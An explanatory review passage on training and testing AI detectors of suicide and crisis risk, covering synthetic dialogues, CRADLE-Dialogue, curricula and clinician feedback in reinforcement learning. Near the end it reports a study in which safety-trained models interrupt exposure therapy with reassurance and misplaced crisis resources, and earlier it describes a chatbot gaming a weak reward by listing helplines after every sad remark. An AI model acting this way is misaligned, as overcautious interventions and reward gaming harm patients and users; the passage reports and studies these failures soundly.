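A language model can write examples of the rare cases that a service's own records lack. It can also turn a single post into a conversation in which the danger emerges gradually, a pattern that detectors trained on isolated messages tend to miss. Developers can train the detector on these examples in a random or planned order. Training on synthetic conversations has produced good results so far, but mostly on tests that are also synthetic. There is much weaker evidence that a planned order helps.

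### Why real conversations are scarce

People usually disclose thoughts of suicide in private, and few have agreed to let researchers read what they wrote or train software on it. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026) analyses real text conversations from Kids Help Phone, a Canadian support service. The researchers needed a university's ethics approval and worked under a data use agreement. Such agreements can stop a team from publishing its data, which prevents other teams from training on it or checking the results.

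Crises are also so rare in ordinary messages that reading at random would turn up few examples, most of them of the commonest kinds.

Public forum posts are easier to collect, but they usually describe the whole situation at once, unlike a conversation in which risk builds over several turns.

### How developers make synthetic conversations

Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, had language models write conversations between therapist and client from structured profiles of real clients and psychological questionnaires. *YouthSafe* (2025) used a model to write 1,572 conversations, averaging six turns, from definitions of each type of risk to young people. These were meant to balance the types in a collection of real chats. Two models can also talk to each other, with one playing the patient. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes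 simulated patients who disclose danger openly, hint at it or reveal it gradually, along with patients who are not in danger, who can expose false alarms.

The developer also has to decide when to assign the labels. Labelling a conversation "suicidal ideation" before the model writes it is easy, but the model may write one that doesn't fit the label. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that risk described in a patient's background may never emerge clearly in a conversation of limited length, so its team selected transcripts by their content. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* labelled every chatbot reply for all eight of its risk factors, including those that the prompt was not designed to elicit.

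Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Feel?*, used a stricter check when they generated dialogues with GPT-4o for emotion recognition. Two researchers independently labelled each utterance without seeing GPT-4o's label, and the team kept only the utterances where both researchers' labels matched it. This removes mistakes, but in crisis data it would also remove many of the ambiguous cases that a detector most needs to learn.

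Synthetic text does not guarantee privacy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that a generator working from real conversations can produce near-copies of them. The generator also reproduces their biases, including imbalances in which groups of people they represent.

### How CRADLE-Dialogue works

Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, built CRADLE-Dialogue to test whether a detector can tell when a crisis appears in a conversation. They made the test in five steps:

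1. They took 600 Reddit posts from CRADLE Bench, the earlier test set by Byun and colleagues.
2. They gave each post one of seven settings, such as a therapy session, a visit to a doctor, a talk with a friend or a support forum. A clinician helped decide which settings suited which crises.
3. They chose at random whether the crisis would become explicit early (turns 1 to 3), in the middle (turns 4 to 6) or late (turn 7 onwards).
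4. GPT-5 rewrote the post as a dialogue between a user and a listener, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and add no new type of crisis. The dialogues averaged 15 turns, counting both speakers.
5. Four mental health professionals, working in two pairs, labelled the turns.

None of the seven settings is a conversation with a chatbot. People may disclose things to a chatbot in a different order or in different words than they would to a doctor or a friend.

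The clinicians marked the first ambiguous sign of a possible crisis with an **Alert** and the first turn that made the type of crisis explicit with a **Confirm**. Suppose a user says that they "relapsed", the listener asks what they mean, and the user answers that they have hurt themselves again. The first message gets an Alert and the answer gets a Confirm for ongoing self-harm. An Alert records only whether the danger seems ongoing or past, so nobody has to guess the type of crisis too early. Each crisis gets at most one label of each kind. The final labels include 237 Alerts and 476 Confirms, and 160 dialogues have neither.

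In a chatbot, an Alert could prompt a direct question and a Confirm could prompt help suited to the crisis. If the detector recognised only explicit statements, the chatbot would miss the chance to ask that question.

Clinicians found the timing difficult too. The two clinicians who labelled each dialogue agreed on every label in only 323 of the 600 dialogues. A third clinician relabelled the disputed turns in the other 277, but 145 dialogues remained unresolved and went to a senior clinician. In 59 of those 145, all or most of the annotators agreed on which labels the dialogue needed but not on which turns should have them.

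Ongoing Alerts were particularly hard to label consistently. When Byun and colleagues scored one clinician's labels against another's, the F1 ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, depending on the pair and the round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.49 against the final answers. Some of the models' apparent failures therefore probably reflect disagreement about what counts as an Ongoing Alert.

### What training on synthetic dialogues achieved

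GPT-5 converted another 3,058 Reddit posts into training dialogues, inserting the labels as it wrote. Byun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on these dialogues.

In the test, the detector labelled one user message at a time, with access to the conversation so far and its own earlier labels. The turn-level score counts a label as correct only if it is on exactly the right turn, so an otherwise correct Confirm that comes one message late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The dialogue-level score depends only on which labels the detector used, regardless of their position. Both scores below are micro F1, which pools all the labels before calculating F1, so common labels have more influence than rare ones.

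| Model | Fine-tuned on | Turn level | Dialogue level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing | 43.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Synthetic dialogues | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nothing | 41.7 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reddit posts | 45.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Nothing | 33.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reddit posts | 40.3 | 64.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing | 56.9 | 70.1 |

At the turn level, Qwen3-32B's recall rose from 42% to 55% after training, and its precision rose slightly, from about 46% to 48%, so it did not improve simply by flagging more of everything. The published F1 and recall imply that it gave about 92 more correct labels and about 65 more wrong ones. It caught 45% of ongoing Alerts, up from 27%, and 53% of disclosures of current passive suicidal ideation, up from 25%.

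Claude was still clearly better at finding the right turn. But when Byun and colleagues ignored Alerts and counted only which Confirms appeared in each dialogue, the fine-tuned model scored 76.0 and Claude 75.1, a difference too small to rely on. Getting this close to Claude is useful because a service can run the fine-tuned model itself. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

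Byun and colleagues did not train the same base model on both static posts and dialogues, so the table can't show which makes better training material. Qwen2.5-72B gained 7.3 points at the turn level from posts alone, almost as much as the 7.6 points that Qwen3-32B gained from dialogues. The two models also started with opposite faults. Qwen2.5-72B flagged far too much, and training on posts made it more selective, with recall falling from 65% to 59%, while Qwen3-32B missed too much, and training on dialogues made it flag more. Finding out which format works better would require training one base model on posts and, separately, on dialogues made from the same posts.

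### Two published errors

In one error that Byun and colleagues describe, a user mentions old and new wounds and says that a girlfriend bandaged them and suggested a cover story. The clinicians assigned an Alert because the user had not yet said what caused the wounds. Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini and two Qwen models all skipped the Alert stage and labelled the message as ongoing self-harm. This lowers their scores, but it would do little harm in a chatbot, which should ask about the wounds in either case.

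In the other, more worrying case, a user wants to report an ex-partner who they say "was abusing me", but feels stuck because there is no record of the abuse. The clinicians judged the domestic violence to be ongoing. All six models shown labelled it as past, apparently because of the past tense. A system that treats past crises as less urgent would respond too slowly. The user's wording is ambiguous, so a chatbot would do best to ask whether they are safe now.

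Fine-tuning barely reduced this kind of mistake. Qwen3-32B labelled 23% of ongoing domestic violence cases as past before training and 20% afterwards. Varying when the user discloses a crisis does not teach a detector to tell whether the crisis is over. Teaching this would probably require pairs of training examples that use the same tense but differ in whether the danger continues.

### How far the improvement might carry over

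GPT-5 wrote both the training and test dialogues, so the fine-tuned model may have learned how GPT-5 paces a disclosure, for instance by having the listener ask a leading question just before it. Real users don't follow this pattern, so some of the improvement could disappear in live use.

Familiarity with GPT-5's writing is unlikely to explain all of the fine-tuned model's improvement on the test. The two models fine-tuned on Reddit posts also improved, though they never trained on GPT-5's dialogues. Clinicians labeled the test dialogues after GPT-5 had written them, so the fine-tuned model could not score well just by guessing how GPT-5 would have labeled them.

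The training labels are a weaker point because GPT-5's instructions for placing them contradict themselves. GPT-5 had to label a mention of domestic violence charges immediately, as an explicit disclosure, but also had to place each Confirm within a set range of turns. In a worked example of late disclosure, the user mentions such charges at turn 5 and gets no label, because the permitted range starts at turn 11. A detector trained on such dialogues would learn to ignore a clear warning. Byun and colleagues report that a manual review found no substantive problems, so such errors may be rare.

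GPT-5 also put Alerts in 54% of the training dialogues, while the clinicians found them in 38% of the test dialogues. Training on this set may therefore make a detector raise Alerts too readily. The crisis types probably came from models as well, since 3,058 is exactly the number of CRADLE Bench training posts that three models had labelled unanimously. If so, the detector could learn those models' shared mistakes, such as counting abuse between children as child abuse.

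Another result is a reason to be cautious about high scores on synthetic text. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) introduced DeepSuiMind, a set of machine-written posts that only hint at suicidal thoughts. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) reports that its detector reached an F1 of 99.7% on this set, compared with 98.0% on Reddit posts that mostly express such thoughts openly. Hints should be harder to detect than open statements, so the detector may have learned to recognise a pattern in the machine-written text. The two sets could also differ in other ways.

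The best check would be to test the model on real conversations from users who had consented. If that isn't possible, a developer can use a different model to write the test. The K-Bench team compared the patients' side of its synthetic conversations with 50 real conversations between users and an AI system. It also generated extra transcripts with four different models as a robustness check.

### What a curriculum is

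Most training presents examples in random order. Curriculum training usually starts with easier examples, in the hope that the detector will learn a basic distinction before it is trained on exceptions. The developer has to score the examples by difficulty, choose their order and schedule when to add harder ones.

One way to score difficulty is to measure how much human annotators disagree. Elgaar and Amiri (2023), in *HuCurl*, used the entropy of their labels:

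$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of annotators who chose label $c$. If three clinicians agree, $H$ is 0. If they split two to one, it is 0.64. Another option is the average loss of an ordinary model on each example during training. The two measures can disagree, because a model may find a slang term hard that every clinician understands.

Li and colleagues give a simple schedule. They sort conversations by difficulty, in their case mainly by how often the emotion changes within and between speakers, and divide them into $n$ groups, $B_1$ to $B_n$. In epoch $t$, the model trains on

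$$D_t = B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_{\min(t,n)}$$

so each epoch adds a harder group and keeps the earlier ones. With three groups and only three epochs, the model sees the easiest group three times and the hardest just once. In crisis detection, that would give the least training to indirect and gradual disclosures, so the developer should continue for several epochs after the last group arrives.

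### A possible curriculum for crisis detection

| Stage | Crisis examples added | Harmless examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements | Someone says directly that they intend to end their life | Everyday requests and small talk |
| Indirect wording | Someone says goodbye or gives away belongings | Sadness or stress without signs of risk |
| Gradual disclosure | The risk is clear only from several messages together | Long conversations about a hard time that stay safe |
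| Misleading harmless cases | Real disclosures phrased as jokes or fiction | Actual jokes, novels and memories of someone who died |

Every stage needs harmless examples. If they all came at the end, the detector could spend the first three stages learning to flag everything.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) measures a problem's difficulty by how many pieces it is split into across a conversation. Training starts with whole problems and moves to more pieces as the model's results allow. Developers could use the same approach to train a detector for gradual disclosure. They could put a disclosure into one message, then spread the same facts over two messages, then four, so that the detector would have to learn to combine them.

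### Preventing the detector from forgetting

A model that trains only on its newest examples can get worse at earlier ones. For example, a detector could learn to recognise jokes about death in the last stage and become less reliable on open disclosures. The simplest protection is to keep every earlier group in the training pool, as Li and colleagues do. If the pool becomes too large, the developer can instead mix a sample of old examples into each new stage, which is called replay. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that in an experiment on logical reasoning, 20% replay helped most clearly on earlier or easier problems and made less difference on hard ones.

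In one version of Elgaar and Amiri's method, a training example moves to a harder group when the model's loss on it is above the group's average, and to an easier group otherwise. An old example that the model starts to get wrong can therefore regain weight later in training.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a more thorough approach, used in a live general safety filter. Each round trains a new model from the original base on all examples kept so far, then measures the largest drop in F1 on any earlier scenario. Leaving out easy examples made the filter worse. A crisis detector would need a similar check after every stage, with a separate held-out set for each kind of case, because better results on jokes could hide worse results on explicit statements.

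### Does the order matter?

The early, middle and late disclosures in CRADLE-Dialogue add variety, but Byun and colleagues do not describe ordering the training dialogues by difficulty, so the paper does not show whether such ordering helps. Late disclosures are not necessarily harder to detect, since a user can state an intention plainly at turn 11.

A fair test of a curriculum has to keep the examples and the amount of training the same and change only the order. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) does this for mathematical reasoning. If the curriculum starts with a small pool of examples and widens it, the experiment also needs a version that adds examples at the same rate but in random order. Otherwise, the growing pool could explain the result.

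*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) included this control and tried thousands of orderings. Easy-to-hard order brought no real gain in standard training, but it helped when training time was short or the labels were noisy. The finding about noisy labels is relevant here because crisis labels are often wrong or disputed.

More recent results from language models conflict. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-to-hard order beat random order on reasoning problems, and hard-to-easy order did worst. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, neither order did as well overall as an even mix of all the problems. Order seems to have helped in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which covers training on pairs of better and worse replies. Stages ordered by one measure of difficulty scored 8.28, compared with 8.15 for ordinary training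 and 8.08 for random stages.

No published experiment appears to compare easy-to-hard and random ordering of training examples for detecting suicide risk or other crises, and none of the curriculum studies here tests a deployed crisis detector. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

Elgaar and Amiri classified tweets about alcohol use and Reddit posts about cancer. When they used annotator disagreement as the difficulty score, their easy-to-hard schedule with moving groups reached 79.7% accuracy on the tweets and 73.9% on the posts, compared with 78.6% and 73.3% for ordinary training. These gains amount to about 20 more correct tweets out of 1,800 and five more correct posts out of 765. When they used the model's loss as the score, the same schedule did worse than ordinary training on the posts (72.3%). The choice of difficulty score therefore mattered about as much as using a curriculum.

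Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026), in *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, varied the order of whole tasks during training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to sort posts into anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression and suicide, to recognise emotions, and to judge whether a post was positive or negative. Starting with the mental health task gave the best result on that task, while starting with emotions gave better results on the other two. This shows that task order can affect what a model retains, but it doesn't show that easy examples should come first.

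Two safety studies also report gains without isolating the order of examples. In *RealGuard* (2026), a classifier for unsafe requests and replies lost between 0.4 and 1.1 F1 points without its curriculum, but that curriculum gradually introduces hidden reasoning steps rather than sorting examples by difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged curriculum with standard training on preferred replies. Among models that already had safety training, the largest improvement was a fall in harmful replies from 6.7% to 3.8%, measured in a single run. A chat model's refusals are also a poor guide to whether a detector would notice an indirect disclosure.

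Developers could run the missing experiment by training the same base model on the 3,058 synthetic dialogues with shuffled data, an easy-to-hard pool and a randomly growing pool. They would repeat each version with several random seeds and report missed Alerts and false alarms separately. If developers have time or money for only one improvement, adding more clinician-labelled examples of indirect and gradual disclosure would probably help more than reordering the existing examples.

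## Training on clinicians' feedback

Labelled examples can teach a detector to recognise a crisis, but they don't teach a chatbot how to respond to one. In the follow-up experiment on DistressBench, models could usually tell which of two replies met the clinicians' standard, but still judged the other the better one to send. Training on clinicians' feedback is a way to change that judgement. The best-known example is OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI reported substantially fewer bad replies in mental health conversations on every measure in its announcement, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' feedback.

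### What clinicians provide

| Form of feedback | What the clinician does | How developers use it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal answer | Writes a full reply to a difficult message | The model learns to reproduce such replies, as in ordinary fine-tuning |
| Ranking | Decides which of two or more replies is better | A preference model learns to predict the choice, then scores new replies |
| Rating | Scores one reply, or marks it desirable or undesirable | A scoring model learns to predict the rating, or developers drop badly rated replies from the training data |
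| Written taxonomy | Defines the kinds of risk and describes good and bad responses | People follow it when they write examples, and an LLM judge applies it to replies during training |

An ideal answer contains the most information, but it takes a long time to write and doesn't show the model which similar replies would be harmful. Ranking two replies is quicker, but one always wins, even if both ignore the danger. Ratings avoid that problem, although clinicians may rate the same reply differently. A taxonomy can cover the most replies, because an LLM judge can apply it to millions that no clinician will read, but any mistake in it then affects all of those judgments.

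### From a ranking to a score

A preference model gives each reply a score $r$, called the reward. The probability that a clinician prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose a user says they have found a new home for their dog, feel calm for the first time in months, and want help with a thank-you note to an old friend. They don't mention death. In reply A, the model writes a warm note and congratulates the user on feeling better. In reply B, the model offers to help with the note, but first says that giving away a pet and suddenly feeling calm can be signs that someone is thinking about suicide, and asks directly whether the user is.

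A preference model trained on ordinary users' ratings might well favour A, which does what the user asked. If it scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the predicted chance that a clinician prefers B is $\sigma(-0.8)$, or 31%. If eight of ten clinicians choose B, training raises B's score and lowers A's until the predicted share is 80%, which happens when B's score exceeds A's by $\ln(8/2)$, or about 1.39.

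The preference model also has to generalise, since no other user will write exactly this message. If clinicians prefer B in every pair they see, the model may learn to favour any reply that asks a safety question. Developers can prevent this by including similar conversations in which the user is not in danger. For example, a user might have rehomed their dog because of a new landlord and be looking forward to visiting it next month. Clinicians would presumably prefer the reply that just writes the note.

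### Using the score to train the chatbot

In the next stage, the chatbot writes replies, the preference model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y$ is a reply that the chatbot $\pi_\theta$ writes, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities for possible replies diverge from the frozen copy's. The developer sets the penalty's strength, $\beta$.

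The example shows what $\beta$ does. If A and B were the only possible replies, the chatbot that maximises the objective would have these odds of writing B:

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \; e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model wrote B only 10% of the time. With B leading by 1.39, the results are:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of replies that ask about suicide |
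|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

The penalty limits how far the chatbot can move away from replies like those that clinicians ranked, which are the only ones the preference model scores reliably. If the penalty is too weak, the chatbot can find replies that score well but help nobody, such as a list of six helplines after every sad remark.

Developers can also skip the separate preference model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. *InvThink* (2025), a study of safety training, contrasts this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO can therefore use any score, including one set without clinicians' input. The safety reward in that study is one minus the highest risk score that a moderation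 tool gives the reply. Reply A contains nothing objectionable, so it would receive nearly the maximum reward. Such a reward can discourage harmful text, but it will not teach a chatbot to notice a hint.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-5

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had trained to handle distress better. OpenAI describes a process with five steps:

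1. Define the types of harm.
2. Start measuring them, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
3. Have outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk through further training of the model and changes to the product.
5. Check whether this worked, and repeat where necessary.

The company wrote detailed taxonomies of sensitive conversations, describing ideal and undesired replies for each type. It used the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance.

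More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners gave OpenAI feedback, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models and advised on the general approach. These tasks cover all the main forms of feedback, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it used each one. It may have used the ideal responses for fine-tuning and the ratings for reinforcement learning, or used some of them only for testing.

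The announcement gives three results for suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged that 91% of the new model's replies in more than 1,000 hard conversations complied with the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who reviewed replies to hard conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o (n=630). OpenAI estimates that the rate of replies that did not fully comply fell by 65% in live traffic.

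### Why the figures differ

The first result looks much smaller than the others because it is reported as a change in compliance, not as a reduction in failures. Failures fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction. When all the results are expressed as reductions in failures, the three measurements agree most closely on suicide and self-harm.

| Area | Automated test, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o | Live traffic, against August GPT-5 |
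|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% fewer failures | 52% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

The gap between 52% and 61% for suicide may be due to chance. The three clinician samples add up to 1,814 replies, which matches OpenAI's total of "more than 1,800", so 630 is apparently the number of replies, not conversations. If each model wrote half of the 630 replies and GPT-4o failed on 30% of its half, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be roughly 35% to 65%.

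Chance cannot explain the gaps in the other two rows. The baselines differ, and GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August GPT-5 did. The grader may also be more lenient than a clinician. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the automated scores rise from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. These are almost exactly the figures in the announcement. OpenAI explains that this metric checks whether a reply contains anything its policies disallow. A reply can pass that check even if a psychiatrist would not want to send it. Since the same taxonomies guided both the training and the tests, the model may also have learned OpenAI's written standard more thoroughly than good clinical judgement.

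OpenAI also selected the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, which would favor any new model over the old one to some extent. If two models each failed on 10% of conversations, but on different ones, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give the first a score of 0% and the second 100%, although neither is better overall. The effect in OpenAI's test must be weaker, since the August model still passed 77% of the suicide conversations.

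In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI adds that the hard tests are typically very long conversations with bad replies from past models in the earlier turns. The tests therefore measure whether a model can recover from those models' mistakes. This is useful to know, but in live use a better model would make fewer such mistakes to recover from.

The live figure has a different weakness, because OpenAI can only count failures in conversations that it detects. Harmless conversations flagged by mistake matter little if they get good replies both before and after the update, since they lower both failure rates and leave the percentage reduction about the same. Missed conversations are more of a concern because they probably include many indirect disclosures, which the chatbot is also likely to handle worst. The announcement also gives no starting rate, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from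 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

### What caused the improvement

OpenAI reports that the live failure rate fell as the company "rolled out additional safeguards and the improved model". Around the same time, it rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Routing could lower the failure rate without any change to a model's weights.

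The automated comparison of two GPT-5 versions is better evidence about the model itself, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the further training may also have included fine-tuning on ideal answers. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would need to train one copy of the starting model on the ideal answers alone and another on the same answers followed by reinforcement learning, then have clinicians compare the two without knowing which was which. OpenAI has published no such experiment. The clinicians who judged the update came from the same pool as those who helped shape it, so their ratings are not independent.

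The improvement is still well supported. Three different measurements in three areas all showed it, and Transluce's independent tests in 2026 also found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis. But it is unclear which part of the work others should copy, so a small company that hires ten clinicians to rank replies can't reliably estimate how much it will gain.

### What OpenAI has reported since

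OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in September 2026, reports significant gains on hard conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. Such conversations were one of the weak points of earlier models. OpenAI ran its safety tests without the product's other safeguards, so routing cannot explain the results. It also tested these conversations with its safety summaries from earlier chats switched on.

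The same model is less likely than GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests or add needless or judgmental caveats. It also handles harmful requests more safely, so it seems to be better at telling the two apart rather than just more cautious. However, the comparison covers all sensitive topics, and OpenAI does not give a separate result for crises.

OpenAI built stricter rules for users under 18 into the model's training. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including self-harm. Some of the largest gains were on eating disorders, where mpathic had found chatbots weak.

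These results can't be compared directly with the 91% from 2025, because OpenAI has since changed its policies, graders and test conversations. OpenAI itself warns against comparing scores across system cards. The card also describes changes at several stages, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of replies in reinforcement learning, so it is still hard to say what the clinicians contributed. OpenAI has at least widened its tests. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, has sections on MentalHealthBench and on simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. Anthropic also trains Claude for conversations about mental health, and a later section covers Claude's scores.

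### When clinicians disagree

When two of OpenAI's clinicians judged the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians in DistressBench agreed about as often on whether a reply had identified distress. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two clinicians who each called 70% of replies desirable at random would agree on 58% of them.

If every reply had one correct verdict and each clinician independently got it wrong with probability $e$, two clinicians would agree with probability

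$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies an error rate of 13% to 18%. If a preference model were trained on one verdict per reply, about one in six of its labels would be wrong. A majority vote of three clinicians would cut the error rate to between 5% and 8%, but would cost three times as much.

However, more votes help only if the disagreements are mistakes. Some clinicians may think a chatbot should ask about suicide at the first hint, while others may think it should let the person talk first. Anthropic and the VERA-MH team differ on almost exactly this point. A hundred more votes would show how many clinicians hold each view, but not which approach keeps more people safe.

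Reinforcement learning can hide such a disagreement. In the worked example, two of the ten clinicians preferred the reply that wrote the note. With the weakest penalty, the trained chatbot asks about suicide 97% of the time, so the minority's preference has almost no influence on what users see. This may be the right outcome when missing a suicidal person is so much worse than asking an unnecessary question. But developers should decide deliberately how to weigh these two errors, rather than accept whatever balance results from their choice of $\beta$.

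An automated grader applies the same standard every time, so a model can meet that standard far more often than two clinicians agree with each other. A score such as 91% therefore does not mean that any given clinician would approve of 91% of the replies.

### Can a model stand in for the experts?

Training needs far more scores than clinicians can supply, so developers have a strong incentive to let a model do the scoring. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models' ratings match those of experts on the SIRI-2, a questionnaire for people who work with suicidal clients. It describes 24 situations, each with two possible replies from a helper, and respondents rate each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The total score measures how far these ratings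 are from those of expert suicidologists, so lower is better.

| Model | Average rating compared with the experts' | Total score | Comparable group in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 higher | 36.7 | Better than professionals after training in suicide intervention |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 higher | 45.7 | Counsellors with a master's degree |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 higher | 54.5 | Untrained school staff |

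All three models scored replies too highly. This might not matter in a ranking, because adding 0.8 to every score leaves the order unchanged. It would matter a great deal if the developer used a pass mark, because replies that experts consider slightly harmful could pass. The models also did not overrate every reply by the same amount. If they had, their totals would follow the same order as their average differences.

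The team collected the ratings in July 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The test also measures only how well models judge finished replies, not how well they write them. Still, a developer can cheaply repeat the test with any new grader before using it to train a chatbot.

### Reinforcement learning on risk labels

Reinforcement learning can also train the detector itself. The model reasons about a message, gives a risk label and receives a reward if the label matches the human one. Clinicians contribute only the labels, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the model can learn its own way of reasoning towards them.

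In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the model labels a crisis message eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The two correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58.

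If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is a serious problem for subtle crises, because a model that recognises a certain kind of hint only 2% of the time has an 85% chance of missing it in all eight attempts. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) identifies this as a reason that GRPO underperforms on classification, where there are few possible labels and some are rare. It solves this by dropping the groups in which all answers earn the same reward and balancing the remaining ones across the labels. Dropping those groups made training reach its peak three to five times faster. Without the balancing, the model learned to overpredict the most common label, and its performance collapsed on a set of hospital records. The experiments did not involve crisis detection, but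 rare crises would create the same conditions.

Class weights, the usual remedy for rare cases in fine-tuning, also mostly stop working. All eight answers are about the same message, so they share the same true label and weight. Changing the rewards from +1 and −1 to +20 and −20 also makes the standard deviation 20 times as large, so the advantages don't change. A developer who wants missed crises to count for more has to show the model more crises or apply the weight after this step.

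In the most relevant experiment, *Mental-R1*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on eight mental health datasets, including two on suicide, and compared several training methods. Their own method, which builds on GRPO, makes the model reason in five stages: what happened, whether the person sees it as a threat, whether they feel able to cope, how they react, and what mental state this suggests. An extra term in the objective rewards uncertainty in the early stages and confidence in the later ones. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

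| Method | Severity of suicide risk | Suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.1 | 51.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 48.7 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.3 | 53.1 |
| Full method without the uncertainty term | 42.1 | 56.9 |
| Full method | 50.1 | 61.8 |

Standard GRPO did not clearly improve on fine-tuning, since it scored slightly lower on one dataset and higher on the other. The gains came from changes designed for the task. On the severity dataset, well over half of that gain remained without the uncertainty term. Asking a model to consider how the person sees their situation may therefore be useful even to developers who never use reinforcement learning.

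The scores are too low for a working detector. The second dataset contrasts posts about suicide with posts about depression, so guessing would score about 50, and fine-tuning scored no higher. Either the labels are very noisy or the fine-tuned baseline was weak. If the baseline was weak, the new method's advantage would be smaller than it seems. An average weighted towards common labels can also hide failures on the most serious cases, as happened with the encoders in MHDash. Rewarding confidence at the end of the reasoning probably pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, which would make it harder to set a threshold based on the harm done by missed crises and false alarms.

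### Safety training and therapy

A model that learns to offer comfort and helplines may do so when they are unhelpful. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) argues that this already happens in simulated therapy. Its main test used prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until they learn they can bear it. A therapist who interrupts to calm the patient reinforces the avoidance the treatment is meant to end.

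Four models replied to 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions, and three other language models judged the replies. Many replies told the patient to breathe slowly or notice the room. Between 34% and 42% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite included "you are safe". The judges flagged 274 cases of misplaced crisis resources, including 139 from Gemini and two from Claude. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a patient's memory as a present emergency. When one patient recalled being held hostage, it advised them to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

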